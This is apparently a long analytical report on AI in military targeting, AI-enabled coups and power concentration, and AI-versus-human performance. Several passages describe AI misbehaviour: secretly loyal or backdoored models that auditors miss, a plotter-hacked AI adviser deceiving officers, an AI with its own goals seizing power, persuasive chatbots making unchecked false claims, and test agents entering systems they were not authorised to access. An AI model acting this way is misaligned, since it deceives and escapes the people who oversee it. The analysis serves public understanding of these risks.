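Still, AI probably contributed to the strike on Minab in two ways. First, Maven helped a limited staff prepare more than 1,000 targets for a single day, which left less time to check each one. Defense One concluded that the military was selecting targets faster than it could verify the data. This may well be right, but a slower process might not have saved the school. The IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list, so a plan with only 200 targets could have included the same compound. The database had also been wrong for about a decade, which haste does not explain.

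The second is false reassurance. If staff believed that Maven would catch stale data, they had less reason to look for it themselves. A paper list would not have given anyone that impression. This is the part of the explanation most clearly due to AI, though it is probably too small to be the whole explanation.

The rest came from human decisions. Officials chose the pace of the attack, left the databases unconnected, cut the civilian-harm teams and kept them out of the planning. The US also chose when to start the war. According to The Free Press Journal, Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack with no time to plan.

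The Minab strike does not look like abuse, because no published evidence suggests that anyone meant to hit a school. It does not look like a pure error either, because an error, as this report uses the term, happens despite reasonable care. Whether the strike was reckless depends heavily on whether CNN's sources are accurate. If commanders saw warnings that their intelligence was out of date and went ahead to save time, they disregarded a known risk. If they never saw the warnings and trusted Maven to catch old data, they were careless, which may still break the duty to take precautions. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the US military clearly did not take all feasible precautions, and United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

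The two sets of leaks are also hard to reconcile. Bloomberg's sources described staff who expected Maven to flag stale data, which suggests that it did not, while CNN's described visible warnings. Different people may have used different parts of the system, or the warnings may have appeared on so many old records that staff began ignoring them. The Pentagon's computer logs could probably settle this.

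### Lavender and the Gospel

In Gaza, both the software's identifications and the data behind them were reportedly flawed. The main source is Yuval Abraham's reporting for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call. He described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which identifies people as suspected militants.

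The Gospel mainly increased the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said in a 2023 interview that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system had produced 100 in one day during the fighting of May 2021.

Abraham's investigation of Lavender, published in April 2024, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that before October 2023 the army targeted only senior militants in their homes, after lengthy checks on each man. It then decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. Analysts could not investigate tens of thousands of people individually, so the army turned to Lavender.

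Lavender learned from data about known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. Officers set the score above which a person became a target, and lowering it produced more targets. Early in the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, where the army could bomb him.

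About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a policeman or aid worker whose phone records resembled a militant's.

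Reviewing 37,000 names for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would have taken about 6,170 hours, or 26 officers working eight hours a day for a month. Ten minutes may still be too short to establish who someone is, but an army of Israel's size could have assigned the staff. If the officers' account is right, then, the army chose the short review rather than being forced into it by the number of names.

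The officers also said the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill a junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. It often used unguided bombs on junior militants to save more expensive bombs. Software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. A house with ten residents in a half-empty area counted as holding five, even if all ten had stayed and taken in relatives.

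Israel's military rejected much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition, and that commanders must assess the expected civilian harm case by case.

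The officers described what they did, which may differ from the rules in the army's replies. Six officers' accounts cannot establish what the whole army did, and outsiders have not seen the records that would show how long reviews took or how often an analyst rejected a name. If the army's description is accurate, analysts would have removed many of Lavender's mistakes, so its 10% error rate would matter much less, and some wrongful deaths would be errors.

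If the officers are right, the use of Lavender was at least reckless, because the army knew roughly how often the system was wrong and relied on a check that could not find most of the mistakes. The civilian-casualty limits may also have been abuse. International law allows some expected civilian deaths, but not if they are excessive compared with the military advantage. Killing one junior fighter usually brings a small advantage, and it is hard to see how 15 or 20 civilian deaths could be proportionate to it. If they were not, setting those limits was abuse, because the army accepted unlawful harm in advance.

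People set those limits, chose unguided bombs and decided to attack men at home, but Lavender made the policy practical. The army wanted far more individual targets than its analysts could produce, and that shortage of labour had limited how many homes it could bomb for this purpose. AI saves labour in surveillance in the same way, but the consequences for people wrongly flagged are much worse in targeting.

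### Can AI targeting spare civilians?

Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but, in his view, far fewer deaths overall. A fair test would compare AI-supported strikes with those the same army would carry out without AI. Software could check every target on a list, including those no reviewer finds suspicious, against recent satellite images and search public records for schools and clinics. Either check might have saved more than 100 children at Minab. Software could also watch a building for longer than an analyst can and advise waiting until the neighbours have left.

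The strongest reason for doubt is that AI also changes how many strikes an army carries out. Suppose an army without AI strikes 200 targets a day and 2% are wrong, so it hits four wrong targets. With AI, it strikes 1,000 a day and only 1% are wrong, so it hits ten. The army can truthfully say that it has halved its error rate, even though it hits more than twice as many wrong targets. The total might still fall over a whole war if the faster campaign ends sooner, but that needs evidence too. After three weeks, the US was still striking 300 to 500 targets a day in Iran, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026).

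It is also uncertain whether AI lowers the error rate. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. Air Force Times, which cited these figures, also described an experimental Air Force system that was right about 25% of the time in 2021, with a confidence score of 90%. Image recognition has improved since then, so the figures may be badly out of date. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in Iran.

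Software that detects things people miss can still lead soldiers to kill the wrong people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that during the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that the soldiers' own surveillance had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, a claim the US military rejected. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to work out who was in it.

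Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the US introduced Maven in December 2017. He found that civilian harm increased and found no evidence that AI reduced it. This counts against the strongest claims for AI targeting, but it does not prove that Maven caused the increase. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, which could have increased the harm even without Maven.

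Separating the two would require knowing which strikes used AI, and the military may not know. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, asked Centcom about a strike that killed a man named Abdul-Rahman. Centcom first said there was no indication that AI had played a part, then said it had no way of knowing whether the strike was one of 85 that an official had described as using AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found that they did not examine what technology was used to choose the target.

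A useful record would state, for every strike, what the software recommended, what data it used, how old those data were, how long people spent reviewing the recommendation, and what the reviewers changed. Investigators outside the chain of command would count the casualties. With enough such records, researchers could compare strikes on similar targets under the same rules, with and without AI, and report total deaths as well as deaths per strike. They would also need a record of the targets that reviewers removed from the list, because casualty counts would not show that a reviewer had prevented a strike on a school.

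Some of this testing could be done in peacetime. The Pentagon could take old target files whose correct answers it now knows, including the one for Minab, and give them to two groups of reviewers, one with the software and one without. It could then publish how many mistakes each group caught, how many valid targets each wrongly rejected, and how long each took. This would show whether the software helps people notice when a target is a school, though not whether a government accepts too many civilian deaths.

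## Could a leader use AI to seize power or hold on to it?

Rulers need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, so they have to pay, persuade or frighten enough of them to keep the state running. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this limits a government. If it antagonises its security forces, or does too much harm to the people they come from, those forces can overthrow it or stand by while somebody else does.

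### When refusal worked, and when it did not

In August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, the country's reforming president. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they formally commanded all the force they needed. They detained Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank and denounced the coup, and large crowds gathered to protect the parliament building where he was staying. The plotters planned to storm it, but officers of the KGB commando unit assigned to lead the assault refused, and some army units went over to Yeltsin. On the third day the defence minister withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed.

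Some members of Chile's security forces refused to support a coup in 1973, but this did not save Salvador Allende, the elected president. His coalition had won 44% of the vote that March, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), yet the armed forces overthrew him in September and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The heads of the navy and the national police did not join the coup, so the plotters bypassed them and other officers took over both commands. The navy had already arrested sailors who opposed a coup. The military ruled until 1990.

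Both groups of plotters met with refusals, so refusal alone does not explain why only one failed. Part of the explanation may be what soldiers thought other soldiers would do. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought summarises the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory of military coups. Hardly any soldiers want to fight their own country's soldiers, so most try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore mainly need to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. They seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they call the top officers to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Even a tenth of the army may be enough when the rest prefer the old government, as long as they don't know that their colleagues do too.

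On this theory, a refusal matters most when other people can see it. Yeltsin defied the plotters in public, so wavering officers could see that the plotters had not won. In Chile, by contrast, the new heads of the navy and police put their names to the junta's first broadcast, so the armed forces appeared united.

People can also withdraw their cooperation after a coup has succeeded. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it eventually handed power back. Even with its weapons, the government needed the rest of the population to keep the country working.

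### Three ways AI could replace cooperation

The idea that machines could free rulers from this need is older than today's AI. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) noted that most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerned war, and raised the question of what authoritarian regimes might do with them at home. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed version of the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. They acknowledge that this is far beyond the AI of early 2025, but think it plausible within five or ten years.

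One danger is that a leader replaces people with AI that is loyal only to him. Forethought imagines a country that rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival is threatening it. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the robots arrived. Davidson adds that, under current American law, it might be legal to program military robots simply to obey the president, whereas American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution. AI may also be easier to fool than a soldier, because it usually has less information about its situation. For example, a leader could tell it that a court had approved an illegal order.

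AI could also be loyal to someone without its users knowing. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive whose AI workforce was loyal to him could have it build the next generation of AI with the same loyalty, and the military might end up using some of those systems. In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model such a loyalty without anyone noticing.

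*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, treats the problem as more immediate. It says that people can already train simple hidden loyalties into models that anyone can download, and that auditors who see only a model's answers can miss these loyalties. It also mentions a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is much less serious than helping with a coup, but users probably did not expect one person's opinions to influence the answers. The paper is fairly hopeful about defence, partly because a hidden loyalty has to benefit somebody in particular, which gives investigators something to look for. Dave Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), also thinks that defenders have structural advantages.

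The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people control AI much more capable than anyone else's. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American worker. A president could use these copies to find legal loopholes, plan campaigns, or hack the army's own systems. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and have it tell every officer at once that the rest of the military supports the coup. The message serves the same purpose as a broadcast from Singh's radio station, but it is much more persuasive because each officer already trusts the adviser.

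The person with exclusive access could also be outside government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their firm's newest system and gradually start using it for their own ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a foreign enemy could also hack an automated army and take control of it, whereas bombing would only destroy it.

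### How much does the number of people matter?

A small calculation shows why it could matter a great deal. Suppose a leader needs *n* people to carry out an illegal order, and each of them refuses with probability 1%, independently of the others. Then:

chance of at least one refusal = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that at least one person refuses is about 99.996% with 1,000 people and about 18% with 20. If AI replaced 980 of the 1,000, the leader would go from almost certainly meeting a refusal to probably meeting none.

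But one refusal seldom stops an order. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army sent them in without him. If the order fails only when at least 20 of the 1,000 people refuse, it has about a 0.3% chance of failing, so needing a large group to carry it out offers little protection.

Refusals are not independent either, because people watch each other. Suppose that 95% of the time the order looks acceptable, or everyone else seems to be obeying, and nobody refuses. The other 5% of the time, something breaks the spell and each person refuses with probability 20%. The average refusal rate is still 1%, but the results for 1,000 people are very different:

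| How the 1,000 people decide | At least one refusal | At least 20 refusals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independently | 99.996% | 0.3% |
| Influenced by each other | 5% | 5% |

Mutual influence makes it much less likely that anyone refuses, but about 15 times as likely that there are enough refusals to stop the order. The second row looks more like real coups, which usually either meet little resistance or collapse.

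It also weakens the case for judging the risk by how many people a leader needs. Under the same assumptions, a leader who needs only 20 people still meets at least one refusal about 5% of the time, the same as one who needs 1,000. But a small group has another advantage, because the leader can choose its members. If he finds 20 people who each have only a 0.1% chance of refusing, the original formula gives a 2% chance of any refusal, rather than 18%. He could not vet 1,000 people so carefully, and some of them would have relatives in the crowd.

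A refusal can still matter if it becomes public. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. But public anger forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following year.

AI might also refuse unlawful orders, if its developers train it to. But copies of one model would tend to respond in the same way to the same order. If a whole army of copies refused, that would be a better check than human soldiers have ever provided, but if they obeyed, there might be no dissenters at all. A leader with access to a copy could also try different wordings in private until he found one that it accepted, which he could not safely do with a general.

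Even refusal may not be enough, because an AI that declines to take part does not stop anyone else. Davidson gives the example of a military in which 10% of the AI systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and would win because the other 90% are designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Forethought therefore suggests that AI should alert independent people when someone asks it to help with a coup. It also recommends preventing any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup, for instance by requiring several officers to approve an order. A coup would then depend again on some people who could stop it by refusing.

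### Objections

Armies still consist mostly of people. Even drones need crews to fuel, arm and repair them, and those crews can refuse orders. For now, this is a good reason to doubt the more dramatic scenarios. It becomes weaker well before armies are fully automated, because past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. It also barely applies to office work, which AI can do without robots.

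A leader's opponents can use AI too. A small opposition party could have it search a 900-page bill overnight for a clause that weakens the courts. If everyone has similar systems, the leader's advantage shrinks, which is why Forethought wants AI that is good at strategy to be widely available. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, similarly objects that AI safety policy restricts access to the most advanced systems and so leaves a handful of private companies to decide who may work with them. But wide access to AI that can design weapons would help terrorists. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing the dangerous capabilities with several overseers rather than the public. Even equal access to AI would leave a leader with other advantages, such as command of the police.

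Legitimacy also matters. Davidson says that leaders who dismantle a democracy usually need an ideology their supporters can rally behind, which limits how openly they can grab power. AI would not make an unpopular leader popular unless it were extremely persuasive, but it could make popular support less necessary. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they don't depend on their citizens' taxes, and Forethought thinks that revenue from AI could have the same effect. Davidson went further in speaking to 80,000 Hours, arguing that a country would no longer need an empowered and healthy population to be competitive. That would require AI to do most of the economy's work, so it is one of the more distant possibilities.

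Many autocracies have also lasted a long time without AI, including North Korea, which the Kim family has ruled since 1948. AI may add little where a ruler has already crushed all opposition. But many rulers are overthrown by members of their own regime. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which soldiers or other members of the elite seized power. A dictator who no longer needed generals because AI could do their work would have less to fear from them.

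The same technology could protect an elected government. If Allende's armed forces had been machines that reliably obeyed the constitution, Pinochet would have had no troops for his coup. In an online discussion of *On AI Weapons*, one participant replied that the abuses would outweigh this benefit, because decent but weak governments could not afford enough of the weapons and face fewer violent revolts than tyrannical ones. The point about cost seems right, although a government does not need many weapons to defend a presidential palace.

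Finally, a leader who replaces his soldiers with AI has to trust it. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, made this point in response to *AI-enabled coups*. The leader cannot easily rely on people to control the AI while he is using it to overpower them, so a system with goals of its own would have a good opportunity to take power itself. This risk ought to deter a careful leader, but it may not deter one who expects to go to prison if he loses office.

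### A sudden coup or slow entrenchment?

Most of these objections are stronger against a sudden coup than against an elected government that removes the checks on its power one at a time. This gradual process needs no robots, and much of it can be legal. The government appoints loyal judges, changes the election rules and makes life difficult for its critics. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. He also names Hungary as a recent case. Established democracies have rarely suffered military coups, but they have resisted this kind of erosion less well.

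AI can already help with parts of seizing or holding power, because governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Suppose a government wanted to audit all 50,000 donors to an opposition party. If each audit took 20 hours, the work would take about 560 people a year. Some of them would notice what the donors had in common, and one might tell a journalist. AI could do most of the work in days, with a few loyal officials in charge. AI tools for watching opponents would save labour in the same way.

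In the United States, this concern came up in 2025, when Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency tried to hand government work to AI. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) judged that Musk's vision had more to do with consolidating power than with helping the public, but added that a different administration could use the same technology well. Replacing civil servants with AI is not in itself a power grab, and an AI that processes pension claims faster is an improvement if people can still appeal. Forethought is more concerned about replacing staff at institutions that check the government, such as electoral commissions, because an employee there can refuse to falsify a result or report someone who does.

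Hadshar thinks that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. As Qureshi summarises her view, elections, courts and strikes could all formally continue but no longer have much effect on a small group with very capable AI. A slow process like this is harder to resist because it may never require anyone to decide whether to fire on a crowd, and an official who would refuse to do that might still sign a contract for new software.

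Slow entrenchment is more plausible than a robot-backed coup, at least for the next few years. It has happened recently without AI, and it could use tools that governments already have, while a robot-backed coup needs technology that no army has deployed at scale. But there is little evidence that AI would make the difference between success and failure. The Chinese study of facial recognition and protest comes closest, and it concerns a government that was already firmly in power. Davidson has put the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. That figure is best read as one informed person's judgement, because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate it.

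## At which tasks does AI already outperform people, and at which does it not?

A leader can replace analysts, officers or soldiers with AI only if it does their work well enough. If it outperforms them, they will also find its work harder to check. Researchers have compared AI with people at some tasks by giving both the same problems. The results depend heavily on who the people were and how closely the problems resembled the real job.

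### Perception

In a 2018 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), face-recognition programs searched mugshots of about 12 million people for somebody who was in the collection. The best program failed in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% for the best program in 2014. No human team could search that many photographs, so AI outperforms people at this task.

People can compete with AI at judging whether two photographs show the same person. In another 2018 study, NIST scientists and academic researchers gave forensic examiners, who compare faces for courts and police, three months to judge 20 difficult pairs. The best program scored slightly higher than the typical examiner, but some examiners did as well or better. That program dates from 2017, and software has improved since.

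AI is also good at working out where someone took a photograph, which could help an army find a target or the police find a dissident. In the game GeoGuessr, players see a street-level view and mark its location on a map. In 2023, a Stanford University program called PIGEON won all six games against Trevor Rainbolt, one of the best-known professional players. Street-level views are sharp and usually show a road, so they are easier to locate than a blurred picture of a room.

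Whether AI outperforms people at recognising objects seems to depend on the task. *Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a US Army staff-college thesis, lists image recognition among the tasks at which AI had already outperformed people, citing a competition in which software sorts photographs into categories. But Maven did worse than human analysts in the Pentagon's 2024 figures. A competition photograph usually shows its subject clearly, whereas Maven has to find vehicles from above, sometimes through bad weather.

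### Action

In 2023, University of Zurich researchers reported in *Nature* that their software, Swift, had raced small drones against three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. If Swift and the champions were evenly matched, Swift would still win 15 or more races about a fifth of the time, so the count alone does not prove that Swift was better. Swift also set the fastest time. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi, using a single forward-facing camera. Both drones flew through marked gates on a fixed course, and nobody tried to jam them or shoot them down.

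AI has also beaten a fighter pilot, but only in simulation. In 2020, a company's program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Unlike a real pilot, the program always knew exactly where its opponent was, and it relied on head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid as too dangerous. In 2023, AI flew a modified F-16 in mock combat against a human-piloted F-16. The Air Force called the flights a success but did not say who won.

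### Military planning

Planning has had more direct tests. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments, companies quickly build planning software, and the Air Force compares the software's plans with those that military staff write for similar problems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that in DASH-2, staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times as fast per plan.

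Some of the AI plans in DASH-2 would not have worked, and their mistakes were subtle. One, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, called for infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. According to an official release from the Air Force's Air University, the software was about as accurate as people, and two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, but a commander needs only one good solution, so most of the extra speed is wasted unless there is a reliable way to find it.

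The difference in quality was much larger in DASH-3, held in September 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans by American, Canadian and British personnel. The people typically took about 19 minutes, and the AI less than one.

John Ohlund, the colonel in charge, described several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, and the human planners forgot or misremembered much of it under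 pressure. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance so that its software could use them. Writing these plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that forces can carry out.

The comparison was also between the best of several tools and the people as a group. Henley does not give the other tools' scores, and quotes a participant who described some AI plans as "about 80% solutions". Still, the best tool's lead is large, and people in real wars are often rushed, tired and working outside their speciality. DASH-3 is good evidence that AI can beat people in those conditions, but much weaker evidence that it can beat experienced planners doing familiar work.

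In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) found that students at the Marine Corps staff college used a language model more readily when planning outside their own field. For instance, an artillery officer was keener to consult it when he was playing a logistics planner. Students working in their own speciality often found its answers redundant. Officers who used AI during an exercise wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that it helped most with clerical planning work that needs little conceptual judgement.

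AI can save a lot of that clerical work. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college that compared a staff of 14 students with a pair who used AI agents. Both teams did a mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require before proposing a plan. The 14 students took about five hours (roughly 70 person-hours), and the pair took two (four person-hours). Weist and Kepley rated the AI-assisted brief 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% if they left out the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the AI could not draw. The AI-assisted brief also lacked risk assessments, which they blamed on gaps in the agents' instructions. Because they used the human brief as the standard, the rating could not have shown the AI-assisted brief to be better, even though they found its mission statement clearer.

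*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which AI was less helpful. In one, a team asked an AI system for a plan and got one that ignored resource limits. The players noticed after half an hour, but one of them still deferred to the system because "The machine said it was okay." In the other, about a Chinese cyber-attack, the AI never prompted the students to consider Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent goes too far, since the students had missed Taiwan as well. The system also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

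The newer *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests twenty current language models on writing mission analyses for ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. Military planners wrote 1,257 requirements for the analyses. In one scenario, American forces are protecting Cuban civilians while their headquarters prepares plans for regime change. A good analysis has to point out the tension between the two and explain why the staff must keep them apart.

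The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements whose answer was stated in a single document, 49% of those that involved combining several facts, and 33% of those that called for an inference. Most failures were omissions, perhaps partly because the briefs were limited to 3,000 words. But each brief also contained three to five mistakes of types the planners had listed in advance, such as treating an uncertain intelligence assessment as fact.

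These scores do not show whether AI is better or worse than a human staff, because no human staff wrote briefs for the same crises. A tired staff might also miss two-thirds of the inferences. Ideally, outside researchers would run the comparison, because Lafuente-Mercado and most of his colleagues work for Scale AI, which makes the AI system used in the War College exercises. Asking several experienced staffs to write briefs for the same ten crises would be fairly cheap.

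In its newest trial, in May 2026, the Air Force linked several AI tools together, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). One officer said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one. The Air Force was still analysing the data, and this article also does not compare how many human and AI plans would have worked.

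### Persuasion

The best-controlled comparison of AI with human experts is in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the proposal by text with either an AI or a human persuader and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in opinion with the change after a chat about something unrelated.

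| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They were coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

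The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Under these limits it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at spotting false claims. A government that wanted to mislead people could exploit this by using a chatbot without such limits.

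In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. So a ruler could not rely on one conversation to win lasting support, though a conversation just before a vote might be enough. All of these conversations were in text, between strangers, and the participants were paid,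 so the results may not apply to door-to-door canvassing or to people who are free to close the chat window.

### Forecasting and hacking

Forecasting is easier to score than most kinds of judgement, because events eventually settle who was right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record, scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, compared with 0.101 for the best language model. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026, so this gap may already have closed.

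The UK AI Security Institute tests models on hacking tasks and rates each task by the experience a person would need to do it. In December 2025 it reported that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. One model had completed tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. These ratings are weaker evidence than a direct contest with experts, but models released since that report are more capable. An AI that is good at hacking may still not respect limits, and in 2026 AI agents under test entered outside systems they were not authorised to access.

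### Why a test score does not carry over to the field

A test score is an average over the cases in the test, so it can change when the mix of cases changes. Suppose software and a human examiner both match faces in clear and dim photographs. In the test, 90% of the photographs are clear, but in police work only 20% are.

| | Clear photographs | Dim photographs | Score in the test | Score in police work |
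|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software | 98% | 60% | 94% | 68% |
| Examiner | 90% | 75% | 89% | 78% |

The software outperforms people on the test photographs but does worse than them on police photographs, because the two kinds of photograph differ. Mistakes of this sort have led to arrests. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft after software matched a poor image from a shop's security camera to his driving-licence photograph. The error rate can also depend on who is in the picture. NIST found in 2019 that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A police force therefore needs test results for its own cameras and population.

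It is less clear how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems. Zweibelson (2023) argued in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* that today's specialised AI beats people only where the conditions are clearly defined and do not change. In DASH-3, the best tool did much better than people on problems that were unfamiliar to everyone, which counts against a strong version of this claim. But the tool's briefing material contained the facts it needed, whereas in the Taiwan exercise neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned the missing consideration. Novelty may be a bigger obstacle when nobody has told the AI what is relevant.

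Systems that do well in ordinary tests can also fail when an enemy looks for their weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur at the board game Go, won 14 of 15 games against one of the best Go programs, even though such programs easily beat professionals. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses in the Go program. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes an exercise in which eight US Marines had to get past a system trained to detect people. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and another dressed as a fir tree, and the system detected none of them. An army that discovers such a weakness can exploit it repeatedly until the other side retrains its software.

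Tests usually supply current information too. In DASH-3, everybody worked from briefing material the organisers had prepared. At Minab, better reasoning from the same outdated database entry would still have led to targeting a school. A more realistic planning trial would include a few outdated records and measure how often people and software flagged them.

Some decisions have no agreed answer to score people or AI against. Suppose a commander can destroy a bridge before an enemy column crosses it, but expects the strike to kill four civilians in a nearby house. Software might estimate the number of people in the house more accurately than an analyst, and researchers could test that. But whether the strike is proportionate also depends on how much delaying the column is worth, and experienced military lawyers might disagree about that. Researchers could measure how often an AI agreed with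 most of the lawyers, but not whether it judged better than they did.

Experts disagree even on less contentious questions. When four qualified planners graded the same sample for MA-Bench, their agreement was only 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DASH-3's 97% also measures whether plans would work, not whether the strikes in them would be lawful.

The table compares AI with skilled people at each task, using the results above.

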